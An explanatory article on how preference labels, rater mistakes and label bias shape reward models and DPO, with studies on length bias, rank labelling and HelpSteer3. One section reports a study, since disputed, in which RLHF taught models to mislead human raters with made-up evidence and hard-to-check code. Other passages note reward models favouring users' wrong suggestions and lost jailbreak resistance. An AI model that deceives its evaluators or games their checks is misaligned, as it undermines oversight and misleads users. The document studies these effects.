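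A rater who compares two anonymous answers side by side judges both on the same day and by the same standard, without being swayed by either model's reputation. But this works only while the rater can't identify the models. Someone who has used one assistant every day for a year may recognise its common phrases or its habit of ending with a question, and then judge the answer by the assistant's reputation.

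## What models learn from these labels

Training treats a preference label the same way whether the rater spotted an error, liked the headings or clicked the wrong button. What the model learns depends largely on whether the mistaken labels are random or biased in one direction.

### From a label to a training signal

A reward model's score for an answer is called the reward. For each preference pair, let Δ be the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. The reward model's predicted probability of that label is σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. Training adjusts the model to reduce the logistic loss:

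L = −log σ(Δ)

Each training step pushes the reward of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down. The strength of the push is the size of the loss's slope, 1 − σ(Δ), where Δ is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's and σ is the logistic function.

| Δ before the step | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
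| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |

A label that contradicts the reward model's current scores therefore counts about seven times as much in training as one that agrees with them by the same margin. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that wrong labels often contradict the scores, so training can fit the mistakes. But a correct label that exposes a fault in the reward model gets the same extra weight.

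In the next stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

DPO uses the same loss without a separate reward model. It calculates Δ from the language model's own probabilities:

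Δ = β [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

Here π is the probability that the model being tuned would write the answer, π₀ is the same probability before tuning, and β is a constant. If β is 0.1 and tuning has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, Δ is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. The push is still 0.47, so training keeps moving the two probabilities apart.

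If 80% of raters would choose answer A over answer B, a single label records one rater's choice but not the split. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating the 80% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take 62 labels for that pair. Developers rarely collect more than a few, so they rely on the model to average over many similar pairs. With enough such pairs, the loss is lowest when Δ, the model's score for A minus its score for B, is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

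### Random mistakes

Suppose a share e of labels are flipped at random, and a share P of raters truly prefer A. The flips have the same effect as the inattentive raters described earlier, pulling A's share of the labels towards one half:

(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

If raters prefer A with probability P = 0.8 and each label is flipped with probability e = 0.2, A gets 68% of the labels. The best-fitting reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still gets the higher reward, as the better-liked answer always does when e is below one half. Establishing that raters prefer A takes nearly four times as many labels as it would if none were flipped.

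Of the 32% of labels that favour B, half are flips and half accurately record people who preferred B. A single label doesn't show which kind it is. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves a limit on how well flipped labels can be detected. Even someone who knew that P was exactly 0.8, and that flipped and intact labels were equally common, would misjudge a fifth of the labels.

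Reward models can tolerate a fair amount of random error in their labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained one on HelpSteer2 with a quarter of the labels randomised, and it scored 80.4% on the RewardBench test, close to a model trained on the original labels. Random labels are right about half the time, so this is like flipping about one label in eight. With every label randomised, accuracy fell to 53%, about the same as guessing.

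DPO seems more sensitive to wrong labels. Luo and colleagues compared models trained on partly flipped labels with a model trained on clean labels, where a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The model trained with 10% of labels flipped won 45.9% of comparisons, and the one with 30% flipped won 34.5%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also found that plain DPO deteriorated faster than variants designed to resist wrong labels, although the flips in that experiment depended on features of the pair, such as length.

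The formula describes the average of many labels, so these losses don't contradict it. A large language model can memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones, and under the logistic loss, the labels that fit worst produce the largest gradients.

### Mistakes that lean one way

Now suppose raters choose by quality plus b times some style trait, such as length. The worse answer gets the higher score whenever

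b × (its lead in style) > (the other answer's lead in quality)

Suppose response A leads by 1 in quality, response B leads by 3 in style, and raters give style half the weight of quality (b = 0.5). B's overall score is then 0.5 higher, and raters choose it 62% of the time. With 100 labels on such pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a developer might still suspect that B's lead is due to chance. With 10,000 labels, the margin is about one point, and the reward model will have learned more firmly to rank B above A, which is the wrong order.

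Tuning can make a modest bias toward style much more damaging. Suppose each extra paragraph of padding lowers an answer's quality by 0.2 and raises its style score by 1, and the reward weights these so that the net gain is 0.3. Tuning then favors more padding until the penalty for drifting from the original model outweighs the gain. The answers can end up longer than any the raters saw.

A reward model cannot always learn from the labels what raters valued. If the longer answer in every pair is also the more accurate one, the model can fit the labels perfectly by scoring either length or accuracy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this kind of ambiguity does not shrink as the dataset grows. Adding pairs in which the shorter answer is more accurate would resolve it.

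### Length in early reward models

The best-known early evidence that models learn to favour longer responses comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models on three datasets, then used the reward models to tune 7B Llama models. The WebGPT dataset contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated labels.

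| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before tuning, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after tuning, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer answer. This suggests that they relied on length because it was easier to learn than accuracy or relevance.

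Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT prompts, language models used as judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the untuned model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary tuning. These judges may have favoured length themselves. But they preferred the longest of eight untuned answers only 48% of the time, so tuning for length must have changed something besides length. It may have encouraged fuller descriptions.

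The Stack results also show that reward models can learn more than length. After the researchers balanced that dataset so that longer answers had no overall advantage, the tuned model wrote shorter answers than before and beat the ordinarily tuned model 57% of the time. Balancing worked less well on the other two datasets.

### Biases in newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using wrong answers and correct answers in a concise and a wordy version. An older model favoured the wordy version. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to avoid this preference, penalised wordiness so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

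Other biases have lasted. When the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues also took questions that each model could score correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models then favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, and the oldest model did worst. Human raters are also known to reward confidence and agreement, but the tests don't establish that human labels caused these biases. Some may come from the language model that each reward model was built from.

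Correcting one bias can also expose another. Lamparth and colleagues tuned a 3B Llama model with one of the newer reward models and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also sounded more confident and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the length penalty, tuning changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

### Learning to convince raters

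If raters miss some errors, tuning might teach a model to make that kind of error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two 7B models. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

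| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers approved before tuning | Wrong answers approved after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The tuned reading model's answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and fewer contradictions. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect programs often passed every test the students thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

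Later work has cast serious doubt on the reading results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the study's code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models had not received the passage at all. Neither the language model nor the reward model could tell which answer was right, so tuning could do little except make the language model's arguments more persuasive.

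Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used a general reward model, but with the full passages and a newer Llama model that wrote out its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages off again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The cuts therefore explain the lack of improvement better than they explain the original decline. The researchers did not repeat the human ratings or the programming task, where the code had also cut off about a third of the prompts.

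In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defended the missing passage as realistic, because people with little time cannot check a long text either. This is true of some rating work, and raters who cannot check an answer reward whatever sounds right. But the jump in false approvals from 47% to 70% comes from a model that usually had no way to find the right answer, so it is a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary preference tuning.

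### "Rather than" in four preference datasets

Raters can also reward a phrase that readers later find tiresome. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) reported in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* that "rather than" appears about seven times as often in language-processing papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. They compared chosen and rejected answers in four datasets, controlling for length, to find out whether preference labels might be responsible.

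| Dataset | Who judged | Pairs | Odds ratio for an answer with "rather than" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | people | 7,000 | 1.37 |
| HelpSteer3 | people | 22,000 | 1.24 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 270,000 | 1.09 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61,000 | 0.99 |

With an odds ratio of 1.37, the answer with the phrase would win 58% of otherwise even contests. The preference for the phrase is stronger in both human-rated datasets than in either dataset labelled by a language model. However, this is a correlation, and answers that contrast two options may also explain more, so raters may have been rewarding the explanation.

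Zamaraeva and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of "rather than" by testing reward models. They took 424 sentences containing the phrase and replaced everything from "rather than" onward with a clause of the same length that made no contrast. Four reward models from one family scored the original higher in 67% to 71% of cases. The replacement also changed the meaning, so the test cannot fully separate the effect of the phrase from that of the content.

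The researchers had Tülu 3 8B write papers at three stages of its training, and it used "rather than" no more often after preference tuning than before. But the model learned from labels by GPT-4o, which favoured the phrase only slightly, so the result is weak evidence about what models learn from human labels.

The case illustrates a limit of judging one answer at a time. A single contrast can make an answer seem careful, and a rater has no reason to mark it down. Readers get irritated when they meet the same construction eight times in one paper, and no preference pair in these datasets could record that reaction.

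### What accurate inversions teach

When the weaker model's answer is actually better, the model learns something true from the same loss. For example, a label that favors the 26-word bread caption over the 45-word one raises the reward for obeying a word limit. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions from imperfect human rankings. In the corrected reading experiment, a reward model based on human preferences also helped a language model become more accurate once both models had the passage.

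Even a preference for length can carry useful information. Lamparth and colleagues report that reward models agreed with raters less often after this preference was removed, and failed more than twice as often on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. Some of those raters may have been wrong.

In the earlier worked example of two models with different accuracy, raters picked the correct answer on 85% of prompts where only one model was right. A developer who always labelled the stronger model's answer as the winner on those prompts would be correct only 80% of the time, and every mistake would favour a wrong answer from the stronger model.

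## Choosing and labelling pairs for a preference dataset

A developer who has two models' answers to the same prompt must decide which answer to mark as chosen. The cheapest rule is to always mark the stronger model's answer, without asking raters. A developer who asks raters has to pay them and decide what to do when they prefer the weaker model's answer.

### What labelling by rank does to the labels

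Labelling by model rank removes every inversion, including those where the rater was right. In the earlier worked example with a 41.6% win rate, it corrects rater mistakes on 4.8% of prompts, but it also overturns sound judgements on 6.8% and imposes an arbitrary label on another 30%. The table shows the resulting labels as shares of all prompts.

| Kind of label | Raters | Model rank |
|---|---|---|
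| Correct, where only one model is right | 34% | 32% |
| Wrong, where only one model is right | 6% | 8% |
| For the stronger model, where both or neither are right | 30% | 60% |
| For the weaker model, where both or neither are right | 30% | 0% |

In pairs where only one model is right, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 28 points when raters choose and by 24 points when the higher-ranked model is always preferred. Opposite labels on similar pairs partly cancel in training, so rank labels push the model towards correct answers about 86% as strongly as raters' labels do, and they cost almost nothing. This is one reason rank-labelled data can train a model well.

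The bottom half of the table shows a less obvious drawback of rank labels. When raters split evenly on equally correct answers, they don't consistently choose either model's style. Rank labels mark the stronger model's answer as better on all of these prompts, so training also pushes the new model towards the stronger model's length, layout and tone, whether or not readers like them.

The 8% of wrong labels may also be concentrated in one kind of request. If the stronger model tends to ignore word limits, and the weaker model wins mainly on prompts that have them for that reason, rank labels will consistently favour responses that ignore the limit.

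### The Delta Learning Hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested rank labels in a difficult case, using two small models to improve a larger one, Tülu 3 8B SFT, which had not yet had any preference tuning. For each of 264,806 prompts, Qwen2.5 3B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one. No person or LLM judge compared the answers. The 3B model averaged 57.5 on 11 benchmarks, about the same as the 8B model, and the 1.5B model averaged 45.8.

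They compared this recipe with the ordinary preference data for Tülu 3. Much larger models had written many of the answers in that data, and GPT-4o had scored them at a cost of about $10,000.

| Preference data used for tuning | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Ordinary Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

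The cheap data did as well as the expensive data, although GPT-4o rated the cheap data's chosen answers lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44. The recipe also worked on another starting model, OLMo 2 7B, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0. With that model's ordinary preference data, the average was 54.8.

Geng and colleagues argue that preference tuning depends on the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta. Imitating a weak answer in supervised fine-tuning can make a model worse. Preference tuning instead makes the model more likely to write the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and continuing in that direction can make its answers better than both.

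In a small experiment, preference tuning pushed a model far beyond its examples. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After preference tuning on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. When the researchers reversed the labels, it averaged 1.1.

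### Why noisy rank labels can work

A weaker model sometimes writes the better answer, so some rank labels are wrong. Geng and colleagues proved that training can succeed anyway in a much simpler setting, where a student classifier learns from the answers of two teacher classifiers. If θ_c and θ_r are lists of numbers that describe the stronger and the weaker teacher, training moves the student on average in the direction

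θ_c/|θ_c| − θ_r/|θ_r|

Only each teacher's direction matters, not its length. The stronger teacher points more nearly towards the correct classifier, so the difference between the two teachers points partly towards it too, even if both are worse than the student. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' mistakes. With many input features, those mistakes are mostly unrelated to the student's own, so they do little harm if training stops early enough. With more than 2,000 features, at least 90% of teacher pairs that are 70% and 60% accurate improve a student that is 80% accurate.

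The proof assumes that the teachers' mistakes point in random directions. Language models learn from much of the same text and often share misconceptions, so their mistakes are probably less independent than the proof assumes.

To measure how noisy the Qwen labels were, Geng and colleagues also compared them with GPT-4o's, which matched 80.5% of the time. Tuning on GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from labelling by model size, so changing about a fifth of the labels made little difference. Most of the gap came from one benchmark that penalises length, where the model tuned on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o favoured longer answers when labelling.

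Rank labels did not reward length in this dataset, because the 3B model's answers were shorter on average than the 1.5B model's (709 tokens compared with 777). The researchers suspect that the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. If the stronger model's answers had been longer on average, rank labels would have rewarded length.

### Where rank labels go wrong

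Parameter count is most useful as a label within one model family. Across families it can mislead. In Cai and Li's comparison, for example, the 7B Qwen model usually outscored the slightly larger Tülu model.

Choosing the larger model's answer can also fail when both models come from the same family. Geng and colleagues made datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models. The tuned model's results improved as the average gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. But when the 72B model's answers were chosen over those of the 32B or 14B model, the tuned model did worse than it had before tuning. In these cases, tuning made the model less likely to produce either answer. Geng and colleagues suggest that this may be particularly harmful when even the rejected answer is much better than what the model being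 tuned would write.

The worst failure was in safety. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Tülu 3 8B SFT averaged 90.1. After tuning on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, it averaged 74.7, compared with 79.1 after tuning on the ordinary Tülu 3 data. Qwen2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, scoring 57.6 compared with 71.1. Labelling pairs by model size therefore probably marked the wrong response as better on many jailbreak prompts, where a rater who preferred the weaker model's refusal would have been right.

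Choosing the strongest available model to write the answers can also be a mistake. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models as sources of answers for training five base models. Larger and stronger models did not always provide the best training data for smaller ones. The study concerned instruction tuning, in which a model imitates the answers, so it doesn't directly contradict the Qwen results.

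Geng and colleagues evaluated their models mainly on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, code and instruction following, and did not ask people to compare the results. Their experiments support rank labels as a strong option for raising such scores, but provide much less evidence about whether people would like the tuned model's tone or advice.

### How HelpSteer3-Preference collects human labels

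*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that the chip company NVIDIA built from human judgements. It contains 40,476 pairs of answers from 17 models. Two different models answered each prompt, so raters could prefer the weaker one. The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots and cover general requests, science, code and 13 languages other than English.

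More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged science answers needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five raters judged each pair independently. They could search the web to check facts but were not allowed to use a language model.

Each rater chose "slightly better", "better" or "much better" for one of the answers, or rejected both. There was no option for a tie. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, raters first considered how helpful each answer was overall. They then gave priority to correctness and completeness, putting instruction-following ahead of factual accuracy. Clarity and formatting came next. Length and complexity were supposed to matter only if the answers were otherwise equal, and then raters were to slightly prefer the shorter one.

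Raters were also supposed to weigh how serious mistakes were instead of counting them. The guidelines give the example of a user who asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city of the final wrong. The other gets those details right but names England. The first answer is better despite having more mistakes, because it gets the winner right, which is all the user asked for.

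These rules address several causes of bad inversions. A rater who follows them won't choose an answer just because it is long, and should prefer an answer that corrects a user's false belief to one that accepts it. But NVIDIA excluded unsafe requests and requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so we can't learn from the dataset how raters would apply the rules where overlooked errors or excessive agreement might do the most harm.

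### What raters wrote about their choices

Raters justified each choice in one or two sentences. Wang and colleagues searched these justifications for words associated with different qualities.

| Quality | All pairs | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 49.4% | 62.4% | 55.1% |
| Coherence | 49.5% | 56.5% | 54.0% |
| Verbosity | 31.2% | 33.5% | 38.0% |

Nearly a third of the justifications contained words related to length, even though length was supposed to decide only close cases. Raters may still have followed the guidelines, because these words include "detailed" and "comprehensive", which can describe how complete an answer is. Mentions of length were most common for code, where NVIDIA had asked raters to consider whether programs contained enough comments.

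The percentages also depend on how long the justifications are. In the earlier HelpSteer2 data, where justifications were more than twice as long, 67.7% contained a word related to correctness. A developer who compares these percentages across two datasets could wrongly conclude that the raters had different values when they only wrote justifications of different lengths.

Justifications seem more useful for checking labels than for training. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, models trained to write a human-style justification before choosing an answer scored 88.1 on the RewardBench test, while models trained to give only the choice scored 90.0. But someone reviewing an inversion can verify a justification such as "Response 2 exceeds the word limit" in seconds.

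### What filtering does to disagreement

Raters agreed very closely on the labels in HelpSteer3-Preference, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Wang and colleagues measured this agreement after filtering the data. For each pair, they kept the three ratings that were closest together, and they removed the pair if those three differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. They also removed pairs that any rater had rejected outright.

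In the older dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, such filtering raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.843. The researchers kept the three closest ratings for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs where these were too far apart. Agreement rose to 0.878 after they removed another 22% of pairs, those whose average rating rounded to zero.

Filtering like this almost guarantees agreement. If three people rated every pair at random, the pairs that passed the two-point rule would still have a kappa of about 0.8. With five raters, every pair passes, because at least three raters must favour the same answer and ratings on the same side never differ by more than two points. Ratings of 3, 3, 2, −3 and −3 show strong disagreement, but the rule keeps the first three and records a strong preference.

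An unusual rating can also be the best one. Suppose four raters slightly prefer a fluent answer, and a fifth, who looked up its central claim and found it false, strongly prefers the other. A filter that removes outliers discards the fifth rating. Such filters protect a dataset from careless clicking, but they can also discard ratings from people who noticed what others missed. A developer who keeps the discarded ratings and their justifications can look for these cases later.

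### Differences between vendors

NVIDIA hired two companies to manage the raters. Scale AI's raters judged the general, science and code pairs, and most often called one answer "better". Translated's raters judged the pairs in other languages. Their ratings were milder and tended to cancel each other out, so the final labels were most often ties.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to make firmer judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced answers that differed less. Neither explanation is sufficient, because Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2, where ties were the most common result, and the code prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones. Whatever the cause, a rating of "better" may not mean the same thing from one group of raters as from another, which matters if a developer gives stronger preferences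 more weight in training.

Weighting pairs by how strong the preference is can improve a reward model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to that strength, which raised the model's RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7.

### What reward models learned from the labels

Careful guidelines did not remove the effect of length. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English and code pairs and another on the multilingual pairs, then tested both on pairs in which one answer contained a planted error. When both answers were concise, each model preferred the correct one about 85% of the time. When only the wrong answer was wordy, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English and code model and 78.3% for the multilingual model. Both groups of raters had nearly the same guidelines on length, so something else in the data must account for much of the difference.

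A reward model trained only on the code labels chose the working program in 54.8% of the coding pairs in a benchmark called JudgeBench, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues think this is because raters had also considered comments and coding style, which JudgeBench ignores. A developer could run tests to exclude broken programs and ask raters to choose between the rest, though Wang and colleagues leave such combinations to future work.

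### Labels from a small model

A developer who can afford human labels for only some pairs can train a small model to choose the better answer in the rest. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on part of the human labels in HH-RLHF. The model then labelled the remaining pairs without access to the human choices, and the researchers tuned larger models on either its labels or the human ones.

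The small model's labels worked at least as well as the human labels. A separate reward model gave an average score of 4.84 to a 1.3B model tuned on the small model's labels and 4.63 to one tuned on the human labels. For 13B models, the scores were 6.91 and 6.69. In GPT-4's comparisons of answers to 100 prompts, the two kinds of model did about equally well.

Random mistakes largely average out in training, so the small model can improve on the labels it learned from, but it will repeat mistakes that most raters share.

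Tao and Li also found that when the small model disagreed with the human choice, the answer it chose was of higher quality in nearly half of the pairs. They conclude that human feedback can be unreliable. But their result would mean the human was right at least about as often, so replacing the human labels would gain almost nothing on average. The small model was unsure mainly when the two answers were close in quality, so it seems more sensible to treat many of these conflicts as ties than to assume that either side was mistaken.

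HH-RLHF dates from 2022, and its raters were crowd workers with limited quality control. A small model that matches their labels might not match those of the engineers and scientists who worked on HelpSteer3.

### Confidence weighting

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, gave more weight to pairs where the small model was sure of its choice. If d is the small model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, the pair's loss is multiplied by

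weight = 2σ(d) − 1

where σ is the logistic function, as before. A pair with d = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.10 and has little influence on training, while a pair with d = 3 gets 0.91.

The researchers trained the small models on 30% of the human labels and used those models' weighted labels for the other 70% of pairs. They compared the result with ordinary DPO on all the human labels. The figures show how often a reward model scored the tuned model's answer above the one from before preference tuning. Harmless and Helpful are parts of HH-RLHF, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts.

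| Dataset | OPT 1.3B, all human labels | OPT 1.3B, weighted labels | Qwen2.5 7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5 7B, weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Helpful | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Both parts together | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| TL;DR | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

Weighted labels did better in seven of the eight comparisons, even though the small models agreed with the human choice on only 63% to 69% of HH-RLHF pairs. But Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also compared each tuned model with its own starting model, and these starting models had been fine-tuned on different chosen answers. A higher percentage therefore shows a larger improvement, but not necessarily a better final model.

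Weighting also did better than keeping only the most confident 30% of labels, averaging 72.3% compared with 68.5% on the HH-RLHF data. Discarding labels leaves less data, and the best cut-off differed between datasets.

Confidence is a poor guide when a labeller has a consistent bias. Singhal and colleagues' reward models tended to favour the longer answer when they were most confident, so weighting by their confidence would strengthen the preference for longer answers.

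### Which pairs to include

The choice of pairs can matter as much as the labels. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used LLM judges to score answers from 17 models from 0 to 9, then tuned Tülu 3 8B SFT on pairs selected in different ways. They changed one part of the process at a time.

For labelling, the simplest instruction worked best. Labels from a judge that scored each answer alone, without detailed guidelines, produced a tuned model with an average benchmark score of 43.5. Direct comparison gave 41.5, and direct comparison with detailed guidelines and explanations gave 40.3. These results come from LLM judges, so they don't justify giving human raters vaguer instructions.

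He and colleagues found that pairs worked best when the two answers' scores differed by two or three points. The result was 1.3 points lower with a one-point gap and 5.4 points lower with a gap of four or more. Pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 gave a result 9.4 points higher than pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less.

The success of the 3B model's answers is compatible with the preference for good answers, because Geng and colleagues also found smaller gains when the chosen answers came from a model much weaker than the one they were tuning. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the tuned model's own, better ones added little. The studies differ more on large gaps, which did no harm in the Qwen experiments. This may be partly because He and colleagues measured the gap within each pair, while Geng and colleagues averaged it over a whole dataset.

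Another experiment in *AIR* is relevant to labelling by rank. The best datasets paired an answer from the model being tuned with one from another model, and either could be the chosen answer. Tuning on these datasets raised the average score on three benchmarks from 16.9 to 29.4. The average reached only 23.4 when the tuned model's answer was always chosen, and fell to 15.9 when it was always rejected. He and colleagues suspect that in the last two cases the model learned to recognise which model had written each answer instead of what made it better.

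Labelling by rank has the same weakness, because the chosen answer always comes from the same model. Geng and colleagues found that labelling by rank worked when two other models wrote the answers. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller Llama model, its average score rose by only 0.4 points. A dataset that keeps valid inversions avoids this problem, because it includes each model's answers among both the chosen and the rejected.

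He and colleagues raised the average benchmark score from 40.4 to 45.7 with only 14,000 pairs by changing the labelling, pair selection and prompts. Selecting better pairs accounted for nearly half of that gain.

### A procedure for an inversion

Suppose a user asks for one sentence giving the boiling point of water at the summit of Mont Blanc. The stronger model, meaning the one that is more accurate on science questions, correctly answers about 84 °C but takes three paragraphs. The weaker model answers in one sentence that it is about 70 °C, which is closer to the figure for Everest. A rater chooses the weaker model's answer.

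1. **Check the instructions.** The stronger model's answer breaks the one-sentence limit, which counts in favour of the rater's choice.
2. **Verify the facts, or run the code.** The weaker model's figure is wrong by 14 degrees, a worse fault than excess length, which the user can fix.
3. **Inspect the tests.** If the verdict depends on an answer key or a test case, the reviewer confirms that it is right. Here, a second reference for the boiling point would do.
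4. **Compare the lengths.** The stronger model's answer is much longer, so the reviewer asks whether the extra text contains anything the user needs. It doesn't, but that doesn't outweigh the wrong temperature.
5. **Ask a second rater.** The facts settle this case. If they did not, another person would judge the pair without seeing the first choice.

The reviewer would relabel this pair in favour of the stronger model. If the weaker model had given the right temperature, the reviewer would keep the label favouring the weaker model. Two correct one-sentence answers that differed only in wording would be a tie. The reviewer would discard the pair if both temperatures were badly wrong or if the prompt didn't make clear which mountain the user meant.

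Ties can be useful in training. If a developer counts a tie as half a win for each answer, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores both answers equally. A tie between a long answer and a short one therefore counters any tendency to reward length. Discarding the pair would lose this effect.

The worked example shows how much a second rater could help. When only one model was right, sound inversions made up 6.8% of all prompts and mistaken ones 4.8%, so 59% of these inversions were sound. Suppose a second rater is also right 85% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the first. If the second rater also chooses the weaker model, the chance that the inversion is sound rises to 89%. If the second rater chooses the stronger model, the chance falls to 20%. The two votes then cancel, so the estimate depends only on the models' record, which is a reasonable use of model rank. Real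 raters often miss the same errors, so a second crowd worker will help less than this when the error is hard to see.

Researchers have tested parts of the procedure, mostly in other settings.

| Step | Evidence for it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Check the instructions | People with a list of constraints found violations that an LLM judge missed | Whether labels corrected this way train a better model |
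| Verify the facts | Researchers found far more false facts than crowd workers did, especially in assertive answers | How much a web search improves raters' choices |
| Run the code | LLM judges became much more accurate on hard problems and less accurate on easy ones | The benefit for human raters |
| Inspect the tests | Audits of coding benchmarks found many tests that reject correct fixes | The effect on preference labels |
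| Compare the lengths | Balancing whole datasets by length worked well on one of three | Reviewing pairs one by one |
| Ask a second rater | Calculations that assume independent mistakes | The gain in training for the extra cost |
| Mark as a tie or discard | Pairs with a small gap trained a slightly worse model for He and colleagues, who used LLM judges | Whether ties work better than discarding |
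| Relabel | Replacing size labels with GPT-4o's changed the average little for Geng and colleagues | Corrections by people who have checked the answers |

None of these studies applied the full sequence to inversions and then trained a model on the result. Putting a quick reading of the prompt before slower checks is also only a reasonable choice.

A reviewer who examines only inversions can introduce a new bias. In the worked example, that reviewer would see 4.8 of the 6 points of rater mistakes but miss the 1.2 points where raters wrongly chose the stronger model. Discarding the inversions between equally correct answers would have a larger effect. It would remove 30 points of labels and leave the other 30, all favouring the stronger model, just as labelling by rank would. To avoid this, the developer can mix in ordinary pairs, hide which model wrote each answer and have the reviewer apply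 the same rules to every pair.
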